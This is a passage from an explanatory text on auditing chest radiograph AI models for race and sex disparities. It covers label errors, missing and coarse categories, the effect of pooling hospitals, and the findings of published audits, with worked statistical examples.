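Counterfactual images test more directly whether a model uses race. Software first learns from thousands of labeled X-rays how the image varies with the race label. It then estimates the features particular to one patient from their X-ray, switches the label from "Black" to "White", and redraws the image. An auditor runs the disease model on both versions. If the pneumonia score rises from 0.62 to 0.71, for example, the model seems to treat the same patient differently by race.

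The meaning of the score depends on what the software changed. Unless its designers restrict it, the software will change any feature associated with the label in the training data. If White patients more often stood for their X-rays, the "White" version may show a standing patient with a smaller-looking heart, and the score may have changed for that reason. Petersen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for sex. A full "male" version of a woman's chest X-ray would alter torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and the way disease appears. Designers could limit the software to some of these changes, but that requires a correct causal diagram and usually data on every factor in it. Petersen and colleagues knew of no one who had done this for medical images.

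In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and philosopher Lily Hu object that causal diagrams treat a social category as separate from the features it affects. In their view, many of those features help make up the category, so it may make no sense to change the category while holding them fixed.

The objection is hard to avoid with X-rays. Suppose the patient is a Black woman who grew up near a highway in Atlanta. If her race changes but her childhood, her body and the way staff took the X-ray do not, the image stays the same, because a hospital label has no direct effect on pixels. If those other things change too, someone has to decide which ones and by how much, and the result may be an X-ray of a different person.

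The objection doesn't apply to narrower questions, such as how the model would score the same woman with less fat under the skin, or with a bedside X-ray instead of a standing one. An auditor doesn't need generated images to test the effect of position, since many patients in MIMIC-CXR have several X-rays and some probably have both kinds. But patients are usually sicker when they can't get out of bed, and the auditor would have to account for that.

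## What wrong, missing and coarse labels do to a measured gap

If errors in a hospital's race labels are unrelated to the model's mistakes, they shrink the measured gap by a predictable amount. If the two are related, the measured gap can be much too small, too large or even in the wrong direction, and an auditor can't tell which from the dataset alone.

### When label errors are unrelated to the model's errors

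Suppose a model misses a finding in a share *b* of Black patients and a share *n* of everyone else, so the true gap is *b* − *n*. The group recorded as Black is a mixture of patients who call themselves Black, whose share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and others with the wrong label. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of correct labels in the group recorded as non-Black. If the model misses mislabeled patients as often as correctly labeled patients of the same race, the auditor will measure

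miss rate, recorded as Black = PPV × *b* + (1 − PPV) × *n*

miss rate, recorded as non-Black = (1 − NPV) × *b* + NPV × *n*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1).

The multiplier is 1 when the labels are perfect and 0 when they are assigned by coin toss. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* for models trained under a limit on their gap. If the labels have a multiplier of 0.865, a developer who wants the true gap to stay below 5 points has to keep the measured gap below 4.3.

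The next table applies the error rates from the clinics for smokers (a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 98.8%) to 10,000 patients with a finding, 1,600 of them Black.

| | Recorded as Black | Recorded as non-Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,134 | 466 | 1,600 |
| Not Black | 101 | 8,299 | 8,400 |
| Total | 1,235 | 8,765 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 1,134 ÷ 1,235, or 91.8%, and the NPV is 8,299 ÷ 8,765, or 94.7%, so the multiplier is 0.865. If the model misses the finding in 30% of Black patients and 20% of other patients, the auditor will measure 29.2% and 20.5%, a gap of 8.7 points instead of 10.

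The measured gap shrinks only slightly even though the records fail to identify 29% of Black patients, because the 466 mislabeled patients barely affect the large group they end up in. Labels with the same sensitivity and specificity shrink the gap more when the group being identified is smaller, because the patients wrongly added to it make up a larger share of it. If only 500 of the 10,000 patients were Black, close to the Black share in CheXpert, the PPV would fall to 76% and the measured gap to 7.4 points.

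An auditor who knew the multiplier could divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap. To calculate the multiplier, she would need the PPV and NPV among patients with the finding, since only they count toward a miss rate, and values from another hospital might be far off. She would also need about a third more patients to detect a gap of 8.7 points as reliably as one of 10.

The formula applies to differences between rates, such as false negative rates, but not to differences in AUROC, which is calculated from pairs of patients. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) reports experiments in which existing methods for equalizing AUROC across groups became less effective as errors in the group labels increased.

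### When the two kinds of error are related

Now suppose the model misses the finding in 45% of the 466 Black patients recorded as non-Black, while its miss rate for all 1,600 Black patients is still 30%. The labels are as accurate as before, but the measured gap falls to 2.2 points. The table shows this case and three others, all with a true gap of 10 points.

| Miss rate, mislabeled Black patients | Miss rate, correctly labeled Black patients | Measured, "Black" | Measured, "non-Black" | Measured gap |
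|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 36.2% | 34.8% | 19.7% | 15.1 points |
| 30% (unrelated errors) | 30.0% | 29.2% | 20.5% | 8.7 points |
| 45% | 23.8% | 23.5% | 21.3% | 2.2 points |
| 50% | 21.8% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0.0 points |

Above 50%, the model would appear to work better for Black patients. Dividing the 2.2 points by the multiplier doesn't help, because it would give only 2.5 points.

Emergency admissions could produce the third row. When an ambulance brings in someone who can't speak, the clerk may guess the patient's race or pick whatever option the software offers first. Staff X-ray the patient in bed, often with tubes and wires across the chest, and the model may well miss more findings on such images. The same patients would then have the worst labels and predictions. The first row could arise if the labeling errors were mostly in outpatients, who can stand for a clear X-ray.

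One hospital's bad registration form could have the same effect in a dataset that pools several hospitals. Ouyang and colleagues found 135,810 patients whom practices had recorded as non-Hispanic but the census had recorded as Hispanic. Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of them. If the model also did badly on images from places with many wrong labels, perhaps because of their imaging machines, it would make many of its mistakes on patients with the wrong label.

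Car insurance offers a test on real data, in which the related errors made the gap larger. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race. They gave each voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Then they guessed each voter's race from name and address, and compared the price gaps:

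| Labels used | Black–White gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Guessed race, if errors were unrelated to price | $1.71 |
| Guessed race, actual prices | $3.42 |

Of the voters guessed to be Black, 73.9% reported being Black, and 86.1% of those guessed to be White reported being White. The simple formula gives a multiplier of 0.60 and a gap of $1.59. The exact gap, $1.71, is slightly larger because some of the mislabeled voters belonged to other groups, which also paid more than White voters.

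The actual gap with guessed race was twice that. The guesses relied partly on neighborhood, so a White voter in a mostly Black area was more likely to be put in the "Black" group, and premiums in such areas tended to be higher for everyone. This problem was unusually severe here because price depended only on ZIP code, age and gender. But even after adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

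A hospital could find out which case applies by asking a random sample of patients for their race and checking whether the model does worse on those whose recorded race is wrong.

### Small groups inside a large one

If 1% of the patients recorded as M and 1% of those recorded as F belonged in the other group, the measured gap would be 0.98 times the true gap, so a gap of 10 points would measure as 9.8. A small group for whom the model works badly is much easier to miss than this gap.

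Suppose that 1% of the patients recorded as F are transgender or intersex, and that the model misses a finding in 40% of them but only 20% of the rest. The miss rate for the whole group is

0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 40% = 20.2%.

The model fails patients in the small group twice as often, but this raises the failure rate for all women with the finding by only 0.2 points. An auditor would need about 150,000 such women to bring the margin of error down to that size, and she still wouldn't know what had caused the increase. If the small group were labelled, 50 of its patients would be enough to show a problem, because a measured failure rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

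A label might not help if only five or ten patients are in the group. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on simulated patients with known disparities, gives three possible reasons why an audit finds no disparity: there is none, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group is too small for the test to detect anything. The printed output looks the same in all three cases, so an audit that reports "no significant difference by sex" should also state how large a difference it could have detected.

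### Patients recorded as "Unknown"

Leaving out patients whose race is unknown can distort a measured gap, because they often aren't a random sample of their groups. In emergency care data from Britain's National Health Service, *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found that 14.9% of records had no known ethnicity. Ethnicity was more often missing for younger patients, those who needed only low-level care, and those who came rarely or left quickly. Dropping these patients leaves a sicker group with more obvious disease, so a model may appear to miss less disease than it does. This error would be largest in the racial group with the most missing labels.

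Wrong and missing labels can together change a measured gap considerably. In the clinic records that Ouyang and colleagues linked to the census, type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islander patients than among White patients when patients were grouped by the clinics' labels, and 5.5 points more common when they were grouped by the census labels.

Wrong labels probably explain a good part of this. By the study's counts, only about 18% of the patients whom clinics recorded as Pacific Islander were also Pacific Islander in the census data. If the others were as likely to have diabetes as White patients, the mislabeling alone would shrink a gap of 5.5 points to about 1. Missing labels contributed too. Among White patients with no race on file, only 7.1% had diabetes, compared with 12.4% of those whom the clinics had labeled White. Leaving out the unlabeled patients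 therefore made diabetes look more common among White patients than it was, which narrowed the gap. McAdam and colleagues cite a COVID-19 study in which most gaps in infection rates between minority groups and White people also grew once researchers accounted for missing race data.

Missing labels don't always change the conclusion. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* (Banschbach, Singleton and colleagues, 2024) studied a registry of 2,359 children with arthritis at six US centers. Race was missing for 29% of them. Over six months the centers reduced this to 2%, mostly by checking their own hospital records. The children whose labels they recovered were more often Hispanic or in the "Other" category than the rest. Even so, filling in the labels hardly changed the finding that Black children were more likely than White children to have active disease.

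The comparison was weaker than it looks because half of the children without a race label also lacked the disease score, so filling in their race could not add them to the analysis. The share of missing race labels also ranged from 0.5% at one center to 99% at another, where the software that sent records to the registry didn't transfer the race field. Excluding patients labeled "Unknown" from a pooled dataset like this one can therefore remove nearly all of one hospital's patients.

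An auditor who can't recover the missing labels can still calculate the largest and smallest gap they allow, because she knows whether the model missed the finding in each "Unknown" patient. Suppose it missed 300 of 1,000 patients labeled Black, 1,000 of 5,000 labeled with another race, and 125 of 500 labeled "Unknown". Without the "Unknown" patients, the miss rates are 30% for Black patients and 20% for the others, a gap of 10 points. If all 125 missed "Unknown" patients were Black and the other 375 weren't, the gap would be 19.2 points. If the 375 were Black and the 125 weren't, it would be −0.1. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is this wide with fewer than 8% of patients labeled "Unknown", and CheXpert's share is more than three times as large.

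Audit results also vary for reasons unrelated to missing labels. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census survey data to simulate audits that choose between several methods for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed, and therefore a different sample of people, changed it in 54%. This is only indirect evidence about measured gaps, because Tomar hid the labels from the fairness methods but always measured the results with complete labels. It suggests auditors should report how much their results vary between runs before attributing a change to missing data.

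### Guessing the missing race

Another option is to fill in the missing labels by statistical guesswork, or imputation. The usual US method combines three facts: how common the patient's surname is in each racial group, how common the first name is, and who lives in the neighborhood. For each group, it multiplies

P(group, given surname) × P(first name, given group) × P(neighborhood, given group)

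and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) lists the probabilities used to infer the race of a man named Michael Smith in one small area of Nebraska. His surname alone gives a 71% chance that he is White and a 23% chance that he is Black. Multiplying in the probabilities for his first name and the area, where few Black people live, changes the estimate to about 87% White, 11% American Indian or Alaska Native, and 0.4% Black. The method will therefore almost always mislabel a Black Michael Smith who lives there. Its errors depend on where people live, and the quality of their care may too.

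Cheng and colleagues tested the method on primary care records from 7.7 million patients, 5.2 million of whom had a usable race label to check the guesses against. The standard version was right for 86% of patients, and a machine learning version with the same inputs was right for 88%. But 75% of the patients were White, so guessing White for everyone would have been right that often.

Accuracy was much lower for some minority groups. Using names and addresses, the machine learning method correctly identified 72% of Asian patients but only 7% of Pacific Islanders. An audit that used these guesses would leave out nearly all Pacific Islanders or count them in another group. Adding more than 1,000 other facts from the records, including insurance, diagnoses and procedures, improved the results only slightly. The test included only patients with a single race on file, so accuracy may be different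 for patients whose race is missing.

Reasonably accurate guesses of individuals' race don't guarantee accurate measurements of the gaps between groups. Gosciak and colleagues tested the name-and-address method on patients in the same collection of records whose race was recorded late. At individual practices, late labels often distorted a group's disease rate by 10 percentage points or more, and imputation did not reliably reduce the errors. Andrus and Villeneuve note that asking people generally gives the most accurate labels but often the fewest, while inference can label everyone but less accurately. Inference also assigns people a race without their knowledge.

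Public radiograph files lack names and addresses, and Cheng and colleagues found that the rest of the record was no substitute for them. Outside researchers could instead follow Zou's suggestion and use race predicted from the X-ray. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that existing software predicted race in MIMIC-CXR with an AUROC of 0.89, and suggests using such predictions to replace missing labels when training a fairer model. The predictions are riskier in an audit, because a blurred or badly positioned X-ray can cause the race predictor and the disease model to fail on the same patient. The auditor would then have the related errors that the formula can't handle.

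### Broad categories

A label can be correct and still be too broad. If every patient labeled "Asian" is Asian, the PPV is 100%, but the label still combines people with origins in India, China and Korea. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023), using 418,000 emergency visits to the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR. Patients there could choose a broad category or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers sorted patients into four broad groups and 26 narrower ones. Five of the narrower groups were within "Asian": Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian, Korean, and patients who had chosen only "Asian".

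Researchers trained models to predict three outcomes from age, vital signs, symptoms and medical history: hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within three days. They also tested two scoring rules that hospitals already use. For several outcomes and measures, performance varied more among the five Asian groups than among the Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups. Averaged across these four broad groups, variation within a group was larger than variation between groups in nine of twelve comparisons, and sometimes more than twice as large.

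Small groups give noisier results, which could have exaggerated the differences within the broad groups. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups to about the size of the narrow ones, and in the same comparisons the variation within broad groups was still larger than the variation between them. A lack of training data didn't explain much either, since group size was unrelated to performance in predicting hospital admission and in predicting death or intensive care.

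Differences in outcome rates explain some of the variation. Brazilian patients, whom the hospital classifies as White, were admitted less often than White patients overall. The model underestimated their risk, so it missed more of those who did need admission and raised fewer false alarms. An audit that compared only "White" with "Black" would have included them in its reference group.

The study covers a single emergency department, and its models used clinical records, not images, so it can't show whether a chest radiograph model has the same problem or which groups it would affect elsewhere. Most patients, including 92% of the White patients, gave only a broad answer, so the specific groups contain only people who chose to give more detail.

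An auditor of MIMIC-CXR could use the same detailed labels for patients who also have an emergency record, but some groups would have too few cases for a precise estimate. The emergency data include 500 Korean patients. If 25 of them had an X-ray with the finding and the model missed it in 20% of those cases, the margin of error on that miss rate would be about 16 percentage points. Pooling them with other Asian patients would narrow the margin, but the result would mostly describe the larger Asian groups.

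## What audits of chest radiograph models have found, and how to read them

Audits of chest radiograph models have repeatedly found different error rates for patients with different sex and race labels. These gaps can come from differences in patients' bodies, the care they received before the scan, the hospital that took the X-ray, or how people recorded sex, race and diagnoses. Each cause needs a different remedy, but most audits can't show which causes are responsible.

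### The first audits

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three. It compared detection rates for each finding, meaning the percentage of X-rays showing the finding in which the model detected it. The average gap between women and men was 4.5 percentage points in the combined data, 6.2 in CheXpert, 7.2 in MIMIC-CXR and 19.0 in the NIH data. Women had the lower rate for 10 of 13 findings in MIMIC-CXR and 7 of 13 in CheXpert.

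The comparison of racial groups covered only MIMIC-CXR, where the average gap in detection rate was 22.6 points and the largest, for pneumonia, was 44. Hispanic patients most often had below-average results. But each gap is the difference between the best and worst of six groups, and some of the groups were tiny. Native Americans account for 0.29% of the images with a race label, or roughly 80 images in the test set. If a tenth of those showed pneumonia, a single missed image would change the group's detection rate by about 12 points.

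*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined a more dangerous error, in which a model declares a sick patient healthy. Its underdiagnosis rate is how often the model marks an X-ray "no finding" when the X-ray has at least one. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom to see first, the patients it wrongly marked as healthy would wait longest.

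In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. When patients were grouped by race and sex together, the highest and lowest rates were 12.2 points apart. Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that chance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points between groups of this size, so chance alone does not explain the difference.

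Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. The 2021 study interprets this as selective underdiagnosis, because random errors would have raised both rates. The same pattern appears whenever a model gives one group lower scores overall, as in the invented audit with two identical AUROCs. The pattern therefore doesn't show why the scores are lower.

In the NIH data, by contrast, the model missed more disease in men and in patients over 80, although one of the key rates for patients over 80 came from only 37 test images. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, so its patients may differ from those at other hospitals in ways that have little to do with sex.

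"Female" might also mean slightly different things in the three datasets. According to the 2021 study, patients reported their own sex in the Boston and NIH data, while clinicians assigned it at Stanford. The study gives no evidence for this, though, and registration records are a more likely source for all three.

### Disease rates and wrong diagnoses

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that the experiment couldn't show whether the models were biased. One problem is that the groups differ in age and in how often they are ill. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 have no finding, depending on race. For women under 40, the figure is 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. A model that has learned that young patients are more often healthy may give them higher "no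 finding" scores even when they are ill.

The other problem is that the test data may contain the same bias the audit is meant to detect. Suppose 100 Black patients have a disease and their doctors overlooked it in 20 of them. The audit would give a perfect score to a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes, while a model that detects all 100 cases would appear to raise 20 false alarms.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if groups differ in how common disease is, because a patient whose disease is missed is harmed either way. That is a good reason to report a gap in underdiagnosis rates, but fixing it requires knowing the cause. If the gap comes from differences in age or disease rates, developers can adjust the model for them. If the dataset's diagnoses are wrong, radiologists have to read the images again, preferably without knowing the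 patient's group.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) then tried to remove some of these differences in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. To test a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other developers can build on, they trained disease detectors on its output and evaluated them on CheXpert, using the same Asian, Black and White patients as Gichoya and colleagues. They resampled the test images so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates.

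The study measured performance as the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% would give a score of 0.60. Compared with the average over all groups, the score was 7% to 8% lower for women on "no finding" and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). An ordinary model trained only on CheXpert was more accurate and had smaller gaps.

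Age and disease rates are therefore unlikely to explain these gaps. Differences between hospitals can't explain them either, because all the images came from one hospital. Body build, the stage of disease and the patient's position are still possible explanations. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need a severity grade for each effusion and a comparison of patients X-rayed in the same position.

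### A test of 117 models

In 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues asked whether such gaps come from how well models rank patients or from where the decision threshold is set. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine image encoders and 13 findings. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier calculates a score. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set so that the model detected 80% of the X-rays with the finding in a separate set of images.

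The analysis compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If a Boston patient had different race labels at different admissions, it used the most frequent one. The table shows how many of the 117 models had a statistically significant race difference.

| Test patients | Models with a difference in AUROC | Models with a difference in false positive rate | Median gap in false positive rate |
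|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 40 | 117 | 21 points |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0 | 107 | 12 points |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0 | 54 | 6 points |

The zeros don't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group, because the test could miss a moderate difference in Boston. The median AUROC gap there was 0.060, compared with 0.046 expected by chance, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant. At Stanford, the median gap was 0.034, almost exactly the 0.033 expected by chance.

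The study also shows how easily an audit can find a gap that isn't there. When the researchers shuffled race labels randomly among patients, a test that treated every image as independent found a "significant" difference in false positive rates 52% of the time. Some patients have dozens of X-rays, so one unusual patient can count dozens of times in such a test. A test that kept each patient's images together found a significant difference 5% of the time, as expected.

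### How pooling hospitals creates a race gap

The 40 significant AUROC differences appeared only when data from the hospitals were combined. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston. About three-quarters of the Black patients also came from Boston, while about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so comparing Black and Asian patients largely meant comparing Boston and Stanford.

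In an invented example, a model flags 80% of sick patients at each of two hospitals, A and B. It flags 10% of healthy patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, perhaps because hospital B's machines produce hazier images. Within each hospital, these rates are the same for patients of all races.

| | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B | Healthy patients flagged, pooled | AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
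| Black patients | 75% | 25% | 15% | 0.825 |
| Asian patients | 25% | 75% | 25% | 0.775 |

The false positive rate for Black patients is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. For Asian patients the weights are reversed, which gives 25%. The AUROCs come from the earlier formula for yes-or-no predictions, which gives 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.825 for Black patients. An auditor with the pooled data would report that the model works worse for Asian patients, and the developer might collect more X-rays of Asian patients even though the problem is hospital B's machines.

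Pooling data from different hospitals can also hide a gap if the group a model works worse for mostly goes to the hospital where the model works better. Auditors can avoid either error by reporting results for each hospital separately, which only requires knowing where each image came from.

### Why error rates differ within a hospital

Pooling can't explain the gaps in false positive rates within each hospital. These gaps mostly look like a shift in scores, with one group's X-rays scoring lower whether or not they show the finding. Among Boston patients under 40, with the same threshold for both groups, the typical model flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding, compared with 28% of White patients'. It detected 50% of Hispanic patients' X-rays with the finding, compared with 70% of White patients'.

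The encoders' training doesn't seem to cause the gap. Training them on equal numbers of images from each racial group barely changed the typical gap, which was about as large with an untrained encoder. Patients' age and the direction of the X-ray explain at most part of the gap. Of the 117 models, 114 had a significant gap in false positive rates, and 88 still did when the researchers compared patients of similar age whose X-rays were taken from the same direction.

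The remaining explanations would need data that the public files mostly lack:

| Why Hispanic patients' scores might be lower | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Body: a difference in build changes the image | Height, weight and chest width, to compare patients of similar build |
| Care: they have X-rays for milder illness | Severity grades, the reason for the X-ray, time since first symptoms |
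| Hospital: they go to different departments | Department and machine for each image |
| Recording: radiologists' reports mention the same finding less often | New readings by radiologists who don't know the patient's group |

Late access to care, a common explanation for racial gaps, fits these figures poorly. If Hispanic patients usually arrived later, we would expect the models to detect more of their disease, but they detect less.

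Insurance type is a clearer example of a label that stands in for something else. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed significantly by insurance type in 116 of the 117 models. When the researchers compared only patients in the same age band, that number fell to 18. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the insurance gap was mostly an age gap, although the smaller groups also made differences harder to detect. Age gaps can be large. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reports underdiagnosis rates about 20 percentage points apart for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

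### Sex: unbalanced training data

Researchers have tested the sex gaps more directly, because they can change the mix of women and men in the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models on NIH images with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

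Models trained only on men did worse on women, and vice versa. With 25% women in the training data, average performance on women was significantly worse than with 50%. A model trained on balanced data did about as well for each sex as a model trained only on that sex. The results were similar in CheXpert and with two other types of network.

This is good evidence that models need examples of both sexes, but it doesn't explain most of the gaps in later audits. The main public datasets are 41% to 48% female, so they are much less imbalanced than the data in the experiment. In the NIH data, a model trained only on women can still do better in men than in women at detecting pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse.

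### Sex: breast tissue

Some researchers therefore suspected that breast tissue, which Ferrante and Echeveste note is a problem for radiologists too, explained the models' errors. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) by cutting off the lower two-fifths of every X-ray, leaving only the part above the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained.

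The gaps also differed between datasets. For pneumothorax, models did better on men in the NIH data and better on women in CheXpert, whatever the share of women in the training data. When Weng and colleagues trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other, large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH. This suggests that the gaps come from the NIH images or their diagnoses rather than from what the models had learned.

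Cropping removes the lower lungs as well as the breasts, and it leaves differences in bones and body size. Body differences could also matter more with one hospital's equipment than with another's. The earlier comparison by amount of breast tissue would be a more precise test. Still, if breast shadows were the main cause, cropping them out should have narrowed the gap.

Wrong disease labels are another possible cause of the sex gap. The software that extracted the labels could misread "no change from previous" as "no finding". This is most likely to affect patients with many X-rays, and one NIH patient has 184. Results improved, especially in the NIH data, when Weng and colleagues used one image per patient and preferred images with a recorded disease. They interpret this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. These errors would create a sex gap if women and men had follow-up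 X-rays at different rates.

### Sex: treatment and the choice of patients

Treatment can also be visible on an X-ray. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly in the image. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on pneumothorax patients without a drain and on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, apparently because the models had learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax.

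This alone can produce a sex gap. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases with a drain and 40% of cases without one. If 70% of the men with pneumothorax and 50% of the women have a drain in the image, the miss rates are

men: 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 19%

women: 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 40% = 25%.

The six-point gap comes entirely from treatment and the timing of the X-ray. An auditor can check for this by marking which X-rays show a drain and comparing only women and men without one. A model would also be most useful for these patients, since a doctor has already found the problem in most patients with a drain.

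The NIH's choice of patients may matter too. *Sex-, Age-, and Projection-Related Variability in Pneumothorax and Pulmonary Mass Detection Frequencies* reports that, between the ages of 41 and 80, more of the NIH images labeled as pneumothorax show women than men. Women account for only about 43% of the dataset's images of people aged 40 to 79. A possible reason is lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a rare disease that NIH researchers have long studied. It mostly affects women and can make the lungs collapse repeatedly. If many of these images come from patients with the disease, a gap between women and men would partly reflect differences between this disease and more common ones. Each patient's diagnosis would settle this, but the public file lists only what the X-rays show.

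Lotfinia and colleagues' larger comparison also gives little support to a general anatomical explanation. They found no significant sex difference in AUROC in Boston, at Stanford, in the NIH data or in a dataset from two Vietnamese hospitals. In PadChest, from Spain, 8 of 54 models showed a significant difference. Seven of the eight detect an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was higher for women than for men. If anatomy were the reason, one would expect the same difference in Boston. Local habits in judging heart size may explain it better, and researchers could check this by measuring the hearts on the images.

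### Results that don't carry over to other hospitals

Comparing hospitals is hard because their patients differ. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common five findings would be in CheXpert if its patients had the same mix of ages and sexes as those in the NIH dataset. Pleural effusion, for example, appears in 40.0% of CheXpert images and 11.9% of NIH images. Adjusting for age and sex lowered the CheXpert figure to 31.1%, which removed about a third of the gap. Across the five findings, age and sex explained roughly 25% to 40% of the difference.

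Nearly all of this must be due to age. The two datasets have similar shares of women (41% and 44%), but about 55% of the CheXpert images show people aged 60 or over, compared with 24% in the NIH data.

However, the size of the effect is uncertain because the article's figures are inconsistent. A second table, with confidence intervals, gives an adjusted figure of 39.2% for pleural effusion, which would remove only 3% of the gap. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), the adjustment in that table would slightly widen the gap. Anyone with the public files could repeat the calculation, and someone should do so before relying on the 25% to 40% figure.

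Most of the difference remains after the adjustment, whichever table is right. It could come from the kinds of patients each hospital treats or from how software turned the reports into labels. Radiologists could help separate these two causes by reading a sample of images from both hospitals under the same rules.

A fix that works at one hospital may also fail at another. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2024), who studied X-rays, skin images and eye scans, found that models corrected to be fair on data like their training data were not consistently fair on new datasets. This would be expected if the original gap came from local conditions. Suppose a Boston developer lowers the threshold for flagging disease in Black patients because many of their X-rays are taken in bed, where the model misses more disease. In a hospital where most Black patients stand for their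 X-rays, the lower threshold would mainly cause false alarms.

A correction for a purely anatomical difference should carry over better, so the failures are weak evidence against anatomy as the main cause. Better evidence would come from testing the same correction at several hospitals that record each patient's position and disease stage, and the X-ray machine used.

### Keeping the recorded categories

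The simplest option for auditors is to keep using the recorded sex and race labels. These labels are already available, correspond to groups that the law protects, and still show large differences in error rates within a single hospital. Auditors can make these comparisons more reliable by analyzing each hospital and age band separately and by counting patients instead of images.

Acting on an audit's results is difficult. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether separate thresholds help. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already raised objections to separate thresholds in 2021. Thresholds for small groups are unreliable, and the number of groups grows quickly, since two sexes, four races, four age bands and three types of insurance make 96. People may also describe their race differently at different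 times. Making both error rates equal across groups can require deliberately worsening the results for one group.

A hospital would also need a label for every new patient and would have to decide which threshold to use when a patient's race is unknown.

### Adding finer categories

Finer categories would reveal differences that broad ones hide, such as those Movva and colleagues found among Asian patients in Boston. The main objection is that the groups become small and hospitals define them differently. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, describe a project collecting the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients from several hospitals. All the hospitals used the two standard federal ethnicity options, but some offered more than 100 subcategories. Some asked patients with several races to choose "multiracial", while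 others let them tick every race that applied.

Tsalidis and colleagues favor finer categories that suit each hospital's community, as long as the hospital documents them and applies them consistently. National coordination would make the data easier to combine but, according to *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records*, takes a great deal of work by governments, hospitals and software companies. For most audits, a practical compromise is to collect detailed answers that can be merged into the broad groups when numbers are small.

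### Measuring the underlying factor

An auditor can also measure the suspected cause directly, as Albert and Delano recommend for sex. For example, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Fairboard*, tested 18 models that outline tumors on brain scans, using scans from 576 patients in their main comparison. The type of tumor and the extent of surgery predicted accuracy much better than sex did. On a scale where 1 is a typical difference between results, accuracy for one part of the tumor was 1.37 lower for patients with less common tumor types than for those with glioblastoma, the most common type in the study. The largest effect of sex was 0.13. Collecting more scans of rarer tumors would therefore probably improve a model more than collecting more scans of women.

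For chest X-rays, William Lotter used a separate threshold for each direction of the beam. A hospital can do this without knowing anyone's race, because the beam direction is already on file. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, this lowered the racial gap in detection rates from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points in MIMIC-CXR and from 7.5 to 5.4 for a model trained on CheXpert. The gap in false positive rates narrowed less, from 9.2 to 7.9 points in MIMIC-CXR and from 10.9 to 10.5 for the CheXpert model.

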